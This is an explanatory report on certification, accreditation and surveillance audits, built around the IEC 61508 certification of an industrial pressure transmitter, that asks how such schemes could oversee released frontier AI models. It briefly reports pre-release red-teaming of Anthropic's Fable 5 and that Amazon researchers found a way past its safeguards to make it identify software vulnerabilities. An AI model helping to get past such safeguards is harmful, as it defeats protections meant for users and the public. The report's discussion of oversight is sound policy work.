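# Accredited certification and surveillance audits as a way to oversee released frontier AI models

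## What are certification, accreditation and surveillance audits?

Certification is a written statement by an independent organisation that a product, process, firm or person meets stated requirements. In accreditation, another organisation assesses whether the certifier is competent and impartial. A surveillance audit is a later check on whether the certified product or firm still meets the requirements. Makers of industrial safety equipment have used the three together for many years, and several US bills would have private bodies audit AI developers in a broadly similar way. This report covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

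The terms in this section come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Conformity assessment covers any activity that shows whether something meets stated requirements.

### A pressure sensor in a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel that could burst if its pressure rose too high. A pressure transmitter on the vessel sends readings to a controller, which shuts a valve when the reading passes a limit. If the transmitter sticks at a normal reading, the controller won't shut the valve. The plant's engineers need to know how often the transmitter fails this way, and they can't find out by looking at it. *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, says that the people who build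 a safety system typically don't know a component's design closely, and that the component's maker has no direct knowledge of the plant.

One such transmitter is the Rosemount 3051S, which the American firm Emerson offers for safety use. A certification body in Pennsylvania, exida (2024), has certified it against IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. The two-page certificate covers the transmitter with "Software Revision 7.0 and Above", restricts how a plant may install it, and lists failure rates for the plant's own calculations. For one configuration, the rate of dangerous failures that the automatic diagnostics would miss is 40 per billion hours, or about one per 2,850 years of operation for a single unit. The 61508 Association warns that engineers can predict such failure rates only to within an order of magnitude.

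Much of the certifier's work is reviewing documents. For a version of the transmitter with extra diagnostics, exida compared field failure records with predicted failure rates. It also reviewed the factory's quality system, the hardware and software development procedures, the environmental test reports and the safety manual.

The plant now relies on the certifier, which the manufacturer pays for its services. An accreditation body's job is therefore to "check the checkers", as the 61508 Association puts it, by assessing whether the certifier is competent and impartial enough to certify this kind of product. An earlier revision of the same certificate, from exida (2019), carries a mark with the number 1004 under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products.

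The auditors also return after the initial assessment. The next surveillance audit was due on November 1, 2022 on the 2019 revision, and on November 1, 2025 on the 2024 revision. The date moved by exactly three years, as one would expect if the auditors had returned, found the product still in order and scheduled the next visit. ISO/IEC define surveillance as the systematic repetition of assessment as a basis for keeping the certificate valid. A certification body that finds a product no longer meets the requirements can suspend the certificate, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it. These visits are especially important because the words "and Above" appear to extend the certificate to software that Emerson had not yet written at the time of the assessment, so somebody has to look at how the firm handles changes.

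IEC 61508 does not require certification or accreditation. The word "certificate" has no legal protection, so anyone can issue one on any terms. The 61508 Association notes that good unaccredited certificates exist and that accredited ones can be poor, since audits are intermittent and cover only samples. It advises a buyer with a certificate several years old to ask what surveillance has taken place since it was issued. Without surveillance, the buyer has no assurance that the maker has kept up its safety management.

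### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. A first-party assessment is done by the maker, as when Emerson's engineers test their own transmitter. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the result, as when the chemical company sends staff to inspect Emerson's factory before buying its transmitters. A third-party assessment is done by an organisation that is independent of the maker and has no user interest.

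Under these definitions, an outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party, so an AI developer cannot turn an internal review into a third-party one simply by hiring someone to do it. Regulators who enforce product law to protect the public count as second parties, which may surprise people who think of a government inspector as the typical outside check.

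In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that no manufacturer controls may still go easy on a client because it hopes for repeat business, so it can be independent without being impartial. Accreditation therefore covers impartiality as well as competence, but only for specific activities. Accreditation to certify pressure transmitters, for example, does not show that a body is fit to certify aircraft software or an AI model.

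### Testing, evaluation, audit and licensing

Testing uses a set procedure to determine a characteristic of something, such as how far a transmitter's reading drifts in the cold. Test results can support a certificate, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that the requirements are met, and then sign a statement with a defined scope.

AI researchers mostly use the word "evaluation" for tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a model called Fable 5 in June 2026. In the weeks before the release, its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Such tests give a developer findings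 to act on, but they do not by themselves produce a certificate that an outside body could later suspend.

In conformity assessment, an audit is a process in which an auditor gathers information about something and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Financial audits are narrower. An accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts for a past period present its position fairly, and the next year's audit covers a new set of accounts. In a surveillance audit, the auditor checks whether a statement of conformity already in force should remain so.

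A licence is permission from a government, and acting without it breaks the law. A certificate gives assurance that something meets its requirements, but ISO/IEC note that this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Legislators can make a certificate a condition of sale, which gives a private body's decision legal effect, but the certificate is still not a licence. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using it and a sibling model, Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If Fable 5 had been certified, a certification body with doubts about it could have withdrawn the certificate, but that alone would not have obliged Anthropic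 to disable the model.

### Products and management systems

The transmitter's certificate is an example of product certification, which applies to a specified product or version. Certifiers carry out product certification under ISO/IEC 17065. They carry out management-system certification, which applies to how an organisation runs its processes, under ISO/IEC 17021-1.

The obvious example in AI is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A customer can infer from the certificate that a certifier examined how the firm assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects mistakes, but not that the certifier examined any particular model. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes accredited management-system certification as a check that the system "will deliver a consistent and quality service", and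 it places certification of AI products outside its scope.

The same distinction exists in functional safety. A certificate that covers only the first part of IEC 61508 concerns a company's safety management, and the 61508 Association treats it separately from product certificates. Good management presumably makes a good transmitter more likely, but it is weak evidence about the particular transmitter on the vessel. For the same reason, a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence about a particular model.

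### What a frontier AI release consists of

Product certification needs a product, and here AI departs from the transmitter. A frontier release is an assembly of parts:

- The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they hold what the model has learned.
- The system prompt is text that the developer places at the start of a conversation to steer the model.
- Safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests or answers and block them.
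- Tools let the model act, for example by searching the web or running code.
- Access terms settle who may use the release and through which channel.

The same weights can go into releases with very different risks, and a certifier who examined only the weights would have no grounds for treating those releases differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products launched on one underlying model. In Fable 5, which was open to the public, safeguards diverted requests on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In November 2026, Anthropic again released a public and a restricted version of one model, and organisations must apply for the restricted version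 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Tools make a similar difference. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says the model can find previously unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, given "the right tools and access". Less than four weeks later, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's safety documentation to cover a new use of the model, running always-on agents called "dots".

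Developers can alter a release in this way because they usually run the model on servers under their control. Customers send requests to those servers and never hold a copy of the model, so the system that handles their requests can change from one day to the next. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that the company periodically updates the prompt in its Claude apps, and that these updates do not apply to customers who connect their own software to the model. Different versions of a model can also share a name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, while Codex, the company's coding product, kept the older one. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month of release.

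Models with downloadable weights are the exception. Their developer cannot recall or repair the copies that other people hold, and those people can change their copies as they like.

What happened to Fable 5 after June 12 shows a drawback and a benefit of this power to alter a released model. The US order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Access returned on July 1, so a certificate issued at launch would have described a release that had changed within about three weeks. But Anthropic could fix the fault for every user at once, which no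 manufacturer can do for transmitters already installed on pipes.

Outside researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This testing resembled a surveillance audit in substance, but it was not part of a certification scheme, which would have written rules that settle in advance what an assessor must check, which changes require a new check, and how a developer keeps or loses its certificate.

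Whether certification could govern frontier AI after release depends on whether a certifier can certify the model, whether auditors can monitor it in use, and whether another body can vouch for the certifier. The transmitter meets all three conditions reasonably well. It has a model number, a software revision and an established standard to meet, whereas a certifier of Fable 5 would first have to decide which parts of the release the certificate covered and what requirements they had to meet. Auditors of Fable 5 would need to learn about failures among a very large number of users, and to hear of changes that the developer can make overnight. The transmitter's certifier answers to an accreditation body, but for AI assurance, the UK government concluded in 2025 that the market was not yet mature enough to realise the full benefits of accreditation.

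## How does a product get and keep an IEC 61508 certificate?

The first three parts of IEC 61508 contain its requirements, and the other parts give definitions, examples and guidance. The British standards body BSI, which also certifies products, groups the standard's sixteen phases into analysis, realisation and operation (BSI, 2017). For the pressure transmitter, the chemical company does most of the analysis because it knows the vessel. Emerson designs and builds the transmitter, and the chemical company then has to operate and test it for decades.

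### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The chemical company begins with a hazard analysis, in which its engineers work out what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. Suppose they expect the pressure to pass the limit once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst no more than once in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 500 times the pressure passes the limit, a failure probability of 0.002.

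This target determines the safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades for how reliably a safety function must work. The standard has one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand (needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
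| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shutdown on this vessel therefore needs SIL 2. The 61508 Association points out that the grade applies to the whole function, here the transmitter, controller and valve together. The transmitter's certificate reads "SIL 3 Capable" because whether a shutdown reaches SIL 3 also depends on the other parts.

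### Hardware failures

Emerson needs to tell the plant how often the transmitter's hardware will fail by chance during its useful life, before components begin to wear out. The usual method is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). For each way each component in the circuit can fail, an analyst works out what would happen to the output signal and whether the automatic diagnostics would detect the fault. If the analyst can't determine this from theory, engineers introduce the fault on purpose and watch the result. The analyst then takes the components' failure rates from a database of field records and adds them up by type of effect.

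*Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis* (Stewart, 2016) reports the results of exida's analysis of this transmitter. A failure counts as dangerous if it moves the reading by more than 2% of its span, away from the point that should trigger a shutdown, while the signal still looks normal. For the configuration in the earlier example, the analysis gives 82 safe failures per billion hours, 274 dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and the 40 dangerous failures that they miss.

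These figures depend on how the plant has programmed its controller. The transmitter's diagnostics catch only 182 of the 274. The other 92 push the electrical signal above or below its normal range, and the analysis assumes that the controller treats such a signal as a fault. In 33 of the 92, the signal is too low, which on the example vessel would look like low pressure. If the controller treated these signals as real pressure readings, the rate of undetected dangerous failures would be 73 per billion hours instead of 40.

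From the rate, the plant's engineers can calculate the transmitter's share of the probability of failure on demand. A hidden fault stays in place until somebody tests the transmitter. Since it can arise at any time between two tests, it lasts for half the interval on average. With one test a year, or every 8,760 hours, the probability that the transmitter is in a failed state at a random moment is about

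40 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.000175.

That assumes a test that finds every fault. Stewart describes two real ones. In the short test, a technician commands the transmitter to send its highest and lowest signals, which reveals about 52% of the hidden dangerous faults. The longer test adds a calibration check at two or more pressures and reveals about 92%. Faults that a test cannot reveal stay until the plant replaces the unit. If that happens after ten years, the probability becomes

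0.92 × 0.000175 + 0.08 × 0.00175 = 0.00030

with the longer test, and 0.00093 with the short one. The transmitter then takes up 15% of the plant's allowance of 0.002 in the first case and 47% in the second, and the controller and the valve have to share what is left. The same certified device can thus be comfortable or awkward to use depending on how a technician tests it once a year.

All of these results lie in the SIL 3 band, but the certificate allows a single transmitter only up to SIL 2, because IEC 61508 also requires a minimum level of redundancy in case the calculations are wrong. Under Route 1H, one of the standard's routes, a complex device may be used alone at SIL 2 only if at least 90% of its relevant failures are safe or detected. The rounded rates on the certificate give 356 out of 396, or 89.9%, which the certificate prints as 90%. The unrounded rates presumably meet the threshold.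 Still, a threshold this sharp is odd when engineers can predict failure rates only to within an order of magnitude.

exida also certified the transmitter by Route 2H, which relies on the quality of the failure records and doesn't use that percentage. The standard gives no detailed criteria for this route, so exida wrote its own. It requires 100 million hours of field operation for each component, at least a year of installation, and an audit of the process that collected the data. The 61508 Association advises buyers to investigate Route 2H claims in much greater detail than Route 1H claims.

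### Faults that every copy shares

The calculation leaves out systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, software or procedure. If a software fault makes the transmitter misread the pressure under certain conditions, every unit with that software will misread it in the same way, so installing three of them does not help.

Nobody can derive a trustworthy rate for such faults by adding up component failure rates. IEC 61508 instead requires developers to use methods that tend to prevent or expose mistakes, with stricter methods at higher SILs. The result is a separate grade called systematic capability. Stewart gives the example of three transmitters, any two of which can trigger the shutdown. If each has a systematic capability of only 2, the design does not meet SIL 3, whatever the result of the hardware calculation.

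*IEC 61508 Functional Safety Assessment* (Stewart, 2024) describes how exida assessed this side of the transmitter. Emerson had traced each safety requirement to a part of the design and to at least one test. Its engineers had reviewed one another's designs and code, run software that searches code for errors, used only a safer subset of the programming language, and injected faults to see how the device responded. They had also listed the skills each person on the project needed and arranged training for any that were missing. exida first checked whether the documents were complete, then inspected a sample of the requirements, and finally audited the development process in detail.

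The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), reproduces three levels of rigour from the standard. At the lowest level, a tester may rely largely on judgement. The middle level requires objective criteria, such as a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. The highest requires systematic reasoning that the software has the required property, such as a formal proof. The standard informally recommends the lowest level for SIL 1 and 2, the middle level for SIL 3 where suitable techniques exist, and the highest available level for SIL 4. A developer may also use methods that the guidance doesn't list if the assessor finds them appropriate.

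All this evidence is indirect. An assessor can establish that competent people used sound methods and that the software passed its tests, but cannot count the remaining mistakes. The grade therefore depends partly on the assessor's judgement, so the choice of assessor matters.

### The safety manual and the independent assessment

Any component claimed to comply with IEC 61508 needs a safety manual. The manual contains the information a plant's engineers need to use the component safely, and may consist of more than one document. It covers how the component's output can fail, how often each failure occurs, how to test for hidden faults, and the conditions under which the figures hold. For software, it also covers the designers' assumptions and the state to which the software reverts after certain failures. It should include instructions for reporting problems to the manufacturer. The 61508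 Association says that a product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with the standard.

The standard also requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone independent of the work judges whether it has achieved the necessary safety. The required distance grows with the SIL:

- At SIL 1, the assessor can be a person who had no part in the work.
- At SIL 2, the assessor is such a person or a separate department.
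- At SIL 3, it is a separate department or a separate organisation.
- At SIL 4, it is a separate organisation.

Where the standard gives two options for the assessor's level of independence, it favours the more independent one for complex or novel designs. These levels are strong recommendations, and a company that chooses less independence should record its reasons. A large manufacturer's "independent organisation" may be part of the same firm, if the assessors have their own management and resources and are separate from the main development. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, that would still be a first-party assessment.

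A certifier can carry out the functional safety assessment, but certification doesn't automatically include it. According to the 61508 Association, it is not unusual for a certifier to think it has provided only a certification service while the manufacturer believes it has received the formal assessment. This matters for software because the standard expects the assessor to take part from very early in development, and a certifier who first sees the finished product has missed that stage.

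exida performed the transmitter's FMEDA and then relied on it as evidence in its own assessment. exida doesn't let anyone who has consulted on a project help assess it, so it presumably regards the FMEDA as part of the assessment rather than as consulting. The advantage is that Emerson did not produce its own failure rates, but exida was judging its own work.

Before issuing a certificate, the certifier exida compiles a "safety case", a list of every requirement in its scheme with the argument and evidence that the product meets it. One assessor evaluates the product, and once a second assessor approves the result, exida publishes the certificate with a summary report. At BSI, another certifier, staff compare the manufacturer's documents with the standard and point out gaps before the formal assessment begins.

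### One standard, several schemes

IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment and a safety manual, but not a certificate or an accredited certifier. According to exida, the standard requires "evidence of competence" from assessors but no formal authorisation, although most buyers of certified equipment insist on accreditation.

There is also no single worldwide certification scheme. According to *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026), an article from the testing and certification company Intertek, certifiers interpret the standard differently and issue certificates that vary in content and depth. Weak certificates are sometimes discovered only when a project is under way, and the plant may then have to redesign the system or have products reassessed.

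Schemes vary because each certifier wrote its own rules. Several German inspection companies, known collectively as TÜV, offered the first functional safety certificates under an earlier German standard. After IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, certifiers in other countries entered the market, and exida launched its programme in 2005. DAkkS's *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-11190-01-02* (2024), issued by Germany's accreditation body, lists a scheme owned by the certifier TÜV SÜD Rail that applies the first three parts of IEC 61508. exida applies the same three parts through a different scheme. Some manufacturers deal with this by buying two certificates. Yokogawa's *SIL 3 Capable per IEC 61508*, for example, lists one from exida and one from a TÜV company for the same series of transmitters.

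Certificates also differ in scope. One that exida (2022) issued to the German manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs has "SIL 3 Capable" on its front page, much like the transmitter's. But it covers only how one site manages safety in its engineering work, and it includes a disclaimer that it does not cover any product's compliance. The 61508 Association describes a worse case, in which the maker of a level sensor that relies on software asks the certifier to leave out the software requirements. The Association thinks the certifier should refuse a certificate and issue only a report, because the certificate would be worthless and possibly misleading.

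Certification programmes also differ in whether they check a product after certifying it. exida says that many IEC 61508 certification programmes "do not require any surveillance audits". exida competes with those programmes and names none of them, so the remark is partly advertising, but the 61508 Association's guidance gives it some support. The guidance's checklist for certificates includes "type-examination only", in which the assessor examines a design once, and notes that such a certificate might not need an expiry date. A buyer therefore can't assume that anyone has checked a certified product since it was certified.

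### What happens in a surveillance audit

Under exida's scheme, auditors return before renewing a certificate. They first check whether any changes to the manufacturer's procedures still meet the scheme's requirements. They then review the list of engineering changes for any that could affect the safety function, and check the manufacturer's analysis of each one.

The auditors next review field records of how many units the manufacturer has shipped and how many have come back, and look for systematic failures. If they find one, they check whether the manufacturer followed its approved process to correct it and whether the correction worked. They also review the latest safety manual, update the FMEDA if the standard or exida's failure database has changed, and follow up on recommendations from the last audit.

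exida carried out such an audit of the transmitter in 2022, entirely by remote means. Its auditors found the changed procedures and the engineering changes consistent with IEC 61508, and judged that three years of operating history met the standard's requirements. The FMEDA needed no update. They also searched the manufacturer's website for misleading use of the certificate and found none. The public report gives most of these findings in a single sentence each, without the number of changes, units shipped or units returned. A plant engineer who reads it learns that the audit took place and that the transmitter passed, but cannot judge how much evidence there was.

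The interval between audits depends on the scheme. exida revised the Pepperl+Fuchs certificate on October 28, 2022 and set the next surveillance audit for October 31, 2025, the same three-year interval as for the transmitter. BSI visits every year to review changes to the product and the manufacturer's processes. Visits to a manufacturer cannot fully support BSI's brochure claim that certification ensures a product's SIL "remains valid throughout its working life", because much depends on how the plant tests the device, as the calculation above showed.

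### Changing a certified product

Emerson doesn't have to ask exida before it changes the transmitter. Stewart's 2024 report allows Emerson to modify the product "as needed" because exida has audited the company's process for making changes. This is why the certificate can cover software revision 7.0 "and Above".

In exchange, Emerson has to carry out an impact analysis, a documented study of how each change could affect safety. It records the problem that prompted the change, the effect on the product, the components involved, and how much testing the engineers must repeat. Suppose Emerson wanted to add software that smooths out noisy readings. Smoothing also delays a reading, which could matter if the pressure in a vessel rises fast. The impact analysis should identify that risk before anyone approves the change. The engineers would then retest the new code and the code that depends on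 it, and either repeat the validation of the whole device or run selected tests to confirm that nothing else has broken. If the response time had changed, they would also need to revise the safety manual.

When a modification affects functional safety, IEC 61508 requires the manufacturer to return to the appropriate phase of the lifecycle. A small correction might require returning only to coding, while a new safety requirement might require returning to the specification. The manufacturer decides how far back to go. The certifier, exida, sees the impact analyses, lists of reported anomalies and test plans at the next surveillance audit, where it reviews the decisions of the manufacturer's "competent person".

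This keeps repairs quick, since a manufacturer with an urgent fix doesn't have to wait for an outside body. Emerson also has a separate procedure for dangerous incidents in the field, which covers finding the cause, working out a solution and informing customers. However, the manufacturer's engineers may wrongly consider a change harmless. They will then test it lightly, and with three years between audits, an outside auditor may not look at it until units with the change have been in service for a long time. The approach suits a product that changes slowly and a manufacturer with a good record of judging its own changes.

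### Claims that a product is "proven in use"

Some products reach the market with less evidence about their design. For these, IEC 61508 allows a manufacturer to argue from experience instead. If a device has worked for long enough without dangerous systematic faults, its record can justify a level of safety integrity. The 61508 Association says this route is meant for people with close access to the device in its actual application. The device must have clearly restricted functions, and the experience must relate to a specific configuration.

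Even with perfect records, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a device has fewer than 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. That is roughly 3,400 units running for a year. The evidence applies to one configuration, so a significant software change could force the manufacturer to start counting again.

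This route is open to abuse because records are seldom perfect. Manufacturers know most about the units that customers return under warranty. Suppose a firm has 10,000 transmitters in service for three years, or about 263 million hours, and receives ten with dangerous failures. It could claim a rate of 38 dangerous failures per billion hours. But customers often have little reason to return a failed device, especially an old or cheap one. If only a quarter of the failed units came back, the true rate would be 152. For this reason, exida refuses to accept warranty studies as the only evidence, and describes their assumptions as typically "very optimistic".

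It takes a similar view of cycle testing, in which a laboratory operates a device repeatedly and counts the failures. These tests give useful information about wear, but a safety valve may stand still for a year before the plant needs it, and sticking from disuse is a different problem from wear. exida has a commercial interest here as well, since it sells the FMEDA method it recommends, but the objection about missing returns is still valid.

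Field experience is still useful. The 61508 Association's software guide recommends arguments from field experience wherever possible at SIL 3, alongside evidence about the design. It objects to certificates that rest mainly on such arguments, and has found both accredited and unaccredited examples. It advises buyers to challenge the manufacturer and the certifier and to check the safety manual in detail.

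### Losing a certificate

The rules for suspending or withdrawing an IEC 61508 certificate are harder to find than the rules for getting one. exida's *Certification Scheme List* lists the scheme document as QD-004, version V4R5, which exida provides on request instead of publishing. Buyers do have one public signal, the date of the next surveillance audit, which appears on the certificate. exida says this date will show potential customers if a manufacturer has stopped having the product checked. But a plant that bought its transmitters ten years ago has little reason to look at the date.

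Other certifiers publish at least their general rules. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, which concerns management systems, defines suspension as temporary and withdrawal as permanent. DNV may suspend a certificate if the client fails to deal with problems that auditors found or does not allow surveillance audits. TÜV NORD's *Certification suspension and withdrawal* adds that a client can normally regain a withdrawn certificate only by going through certification again.

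IEC 61508 has no common rules for suspending, cancelling and reinstating certificates, so what happens after a failed audit depends on which certifier the manufacturer chose. Common rules are possible in this industry, as IECEx shows. IECEx is an international certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, such as lamps and motors for places where gas may leak. A single document sets these rules for its whole certified equipment scheme (IECEx, 2022).

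### The third edition

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that voting on the first part of the next edition closed on November 13, 2026, but still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists publication as expected in early 2027.

Several changes address weaknesses described above. The new Part 1 sets more detailed competence requirements, adds requirements for the independence of those who carry out safety assurance, and distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability a product has achieved. It also clarifies how AI fits within its scope. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, Part 7 revises the annex on "proven in use" with new wording, explanations and examples. The catalogue's summaries mention no requirement for a certificate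 or surveillance audits.

Certificates will take time to catch up with a new edition. The transmitter's assessment moved to the 2010 edition only in September 2014, and according to the revision history of its FMEDA, the customer had earlier chosen to stay with the 2000 edition. The Pepperl+Fuchs certificate still cited both editions in 2022. For some years, buyers will probably have to check which edition a new certificate cites.

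## Who checks the certification bodies?

An accreditation body checks certifiers such as exida, and accreditation bodies from other countries check the accreditation body. This sequence of checks is called the accreditation chain, and each kind of organisation in it has its own standard.

| Standard | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services |
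| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |

One group of companies may need several of these accreditations. TÜV Rheinland's *Testing and Certification Regulations (TCR)* list three for the German company's work on functional safety and cyber security, one each for its certifiers, laboratory and inspectors. All three come from the German accreditor DAkkS. A sister company has another, under ISO/IEC 17021-1, for certifying management systems.

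Laboratory accreditation saves manufacturers from paying for the same test twice. If a laboratory is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, TÜV Rheinland accepts its results after a plausibility check. Otherwise, a TÜV Rheinland expert has to be present at the test. However, a plausibility check may miss an accredited laboratory's mistake, which then becomes part of the evidence for the certificate.

### The rules for a product certifier

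IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) goes through ISO/IEC 17065 clause by clause. Many clauses concern impartiality. A certifier may not design, make, install or maintain the products it certifies, sell consultancy to its clients, or suggest that certification would be quicker or cheaper with a particular consultant. TÜV Rheinland's test reports list a product's deficiencies without suggesting solutions, presumably because a certifier that proposed a fix would later have to judge its own proposal.

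The certifier also needs a mechanism to safeguard its impartiality, such as a committee that includes clients, users, regulators or consumer groups. No single interest may dominate, and the certifier's own staff count as one interest. If management ignores the committee's advice, the committee may go to the authorities or the accreditation body. However, the standard still lets the client pay the certifier, which is the most obvious conflict of interest. It only forbids the certifier to "allow commercial, financial or other pressures to compromise impartiality".

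The clauses on competence are general, since the same standard applies to certifiers of toys and of gas detectors. For each job in the certification process, the certifier has to set criteria for what staff need to know, provide any training, show that staff meet the criteria, and monitor their work. It must notice when a client's request involves a type of product, a standard or a scheme it has not handled before, and turn the work down if it lacks the competence. Because the certifier sets its own competence criteria, an accreditor has to judge whether they are good enough as well as whether the staff meet them.

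Nobody who evaluated a product may decide whether to certify it. At least one other person must review the results, and that person may also make the decision. The second assessor has this role in exida's scheme. The rule helps when an assessor has worked with a manufacturer's engineers for months and wants the project to succeed. It helps less with commercial pressure, because the second person usually works for the same company as the assessor.

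ISO/IEC 17065 mostly leaves surveillance to the certification scheme. It requires periodic checks if the certifier lets a manufacturer keep putting a certification mark on the product or its packaging. Otherwise a scheme can omit them, so an accredited certificate may involve no surveillance audits at all. TÜV Rheinland offers certificates with and without a mark. It assesses products with its mark every year. A certificate without the mark lasts at most five years, during which TÜV Rheinland may make spot checks but otherwise only responds to complaints.

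Schemes also differ in how they handle changes. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the client to report without delay any change that might affect conformity, and the certifier decides what to do about it. As described above, exida lets Emerson modify the transmitter and reviews the changes at the next audit. Under TÜV Rheinland's rules, a certificate automatically loses its validity when the product changes, and the manufacturer has to order a new evaluation to keep the certification. A TÜV Rheinland client that shipped a software correction at once, as Emerson can, would have no valid certificate for the corrected product until someone had assessed it. ISO/IEC 17065 evidently allows both approaches.

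When a certifier confirms that a product no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate, remove the faulty versions from its scope, or keep it in force under conditions such as more frequent audits. After a suspension or withdrawal, the certifier must make sure that nothing still presents the product as certified, but it must also keep most of what it learns about a client confidential. The public may therefore learn that a certificate was suspended or withdrawn, but not why. TÜV Rheinland, for example, marks withdrawn certificates in a public database and keeps the record of its reasons in an archive.

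### How an accreditor assesses a certifier

In practice, accreditors check certifiers in much the same way that certifiers check manufacturers. ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for accreditors' competence, consistent operation and impartiality (ISO, 2017).

DAkkS's *Step 3* describes an assessment that starts with the certifier's documents. The assessors visit the certifier's office only if they find no serious problem in those documents. There they examine files, interview staff and compare the written procedures with actual practice. They can ask to see personnel records. At a functional safety certifier, for example, an assessor could follow one certified sensor's file from application to certificate, checking who evaluated the software, what qualified that person, and who approved the result.

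The assessors may also carry out a witnessed audit, in which they watch the certifier's staff at work, sometimes on a client's premises. They may notice that an auditor never asked an important question, which the files might not reveal because they record the questions that were asked and the answers. If the assessors find a deviation from the requirements, the certifier has to analyse its cause and extent and show by a deadline that it has corrected the problem.

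Accreditors, like certifiers, keep checking after their first assessment. According to DAkkS's *Surveillance phase Step 5 of the accreditation process*, the accreditor checks the certifier at regular intervals, which it can shorten for a specific reason, and can make an extra assessment at any time if it has grounds. It repeats the full assessment at the end of the cycle. A committee can reduce, suspend or withdraw the accreditation if, for example, the certifier no longer has the necessary staff, repeatedly breaks the standard, or deliberately gives DAkkS false information.

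The length of the cycle varies. The *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022) of ANAB, a US accreditor, sets a maximum of five years for certifiers of management systems, with office assessments and witnessed audits at least once a year. The International Accreditation Service, another US accreditor, uses four years for the same kind of certifier, according to its *AC477* (2023).

One witnessed audit a year is a small sample. If one in ten of a certifier's audits is poor, and the accreditor watches one randomly chosen audit a year for five years, the chance that all five are sound is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An accreditor that relied on witnessed audits alone would therefore be more likely than not to miss the problem. Auditors probably also take more care when watched, which would make the problem even easier to miss. The office assessments may still reveal poor work, and ANAB's figure is a minimum, but a certifier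 can keep its accreditation for years while some of its audits are bad.

### What a published scope looks like

An accreditor publishes what it has found each certifier competent to do. DAkkS's seven-page annex for TÜV SÜD Rail's functional safety scheme covers components for machinery, household appliances, and instrumentation and control equipment. It names the January 2021 version of the certifier's scheme document and lists the standards by number and date, including one for industrial robots and one for gas detectors.

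The annex lists the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so when the third edition appears, the certifier will presumably need its scope extended before it can issue accredited certificates to the new text. Accreditors can reduce such delays by granting a flexible scope. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-ZE-11052-02-03* (2023), which covers TÜV Rheinland's cyber security certification, allows TÜV Rheinland to use other editions of the listed documents in areas that DAkkS has marked. TÜV Rheinland does not have to tell DAkkS or ask its consent, but it must keep an up-to-date list. The certifier can then keep pace with new editions, but DAkkS has to trust it to judge whether its staff are ready for them.

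A buyer also has to check whether the accreditation covers the specific work, because an accredited laboratory can also issue reports that aren't accredited. TÜV Rheinland, for example, offers all the accredited services of its laboratory and inspectors outside accreditation too.

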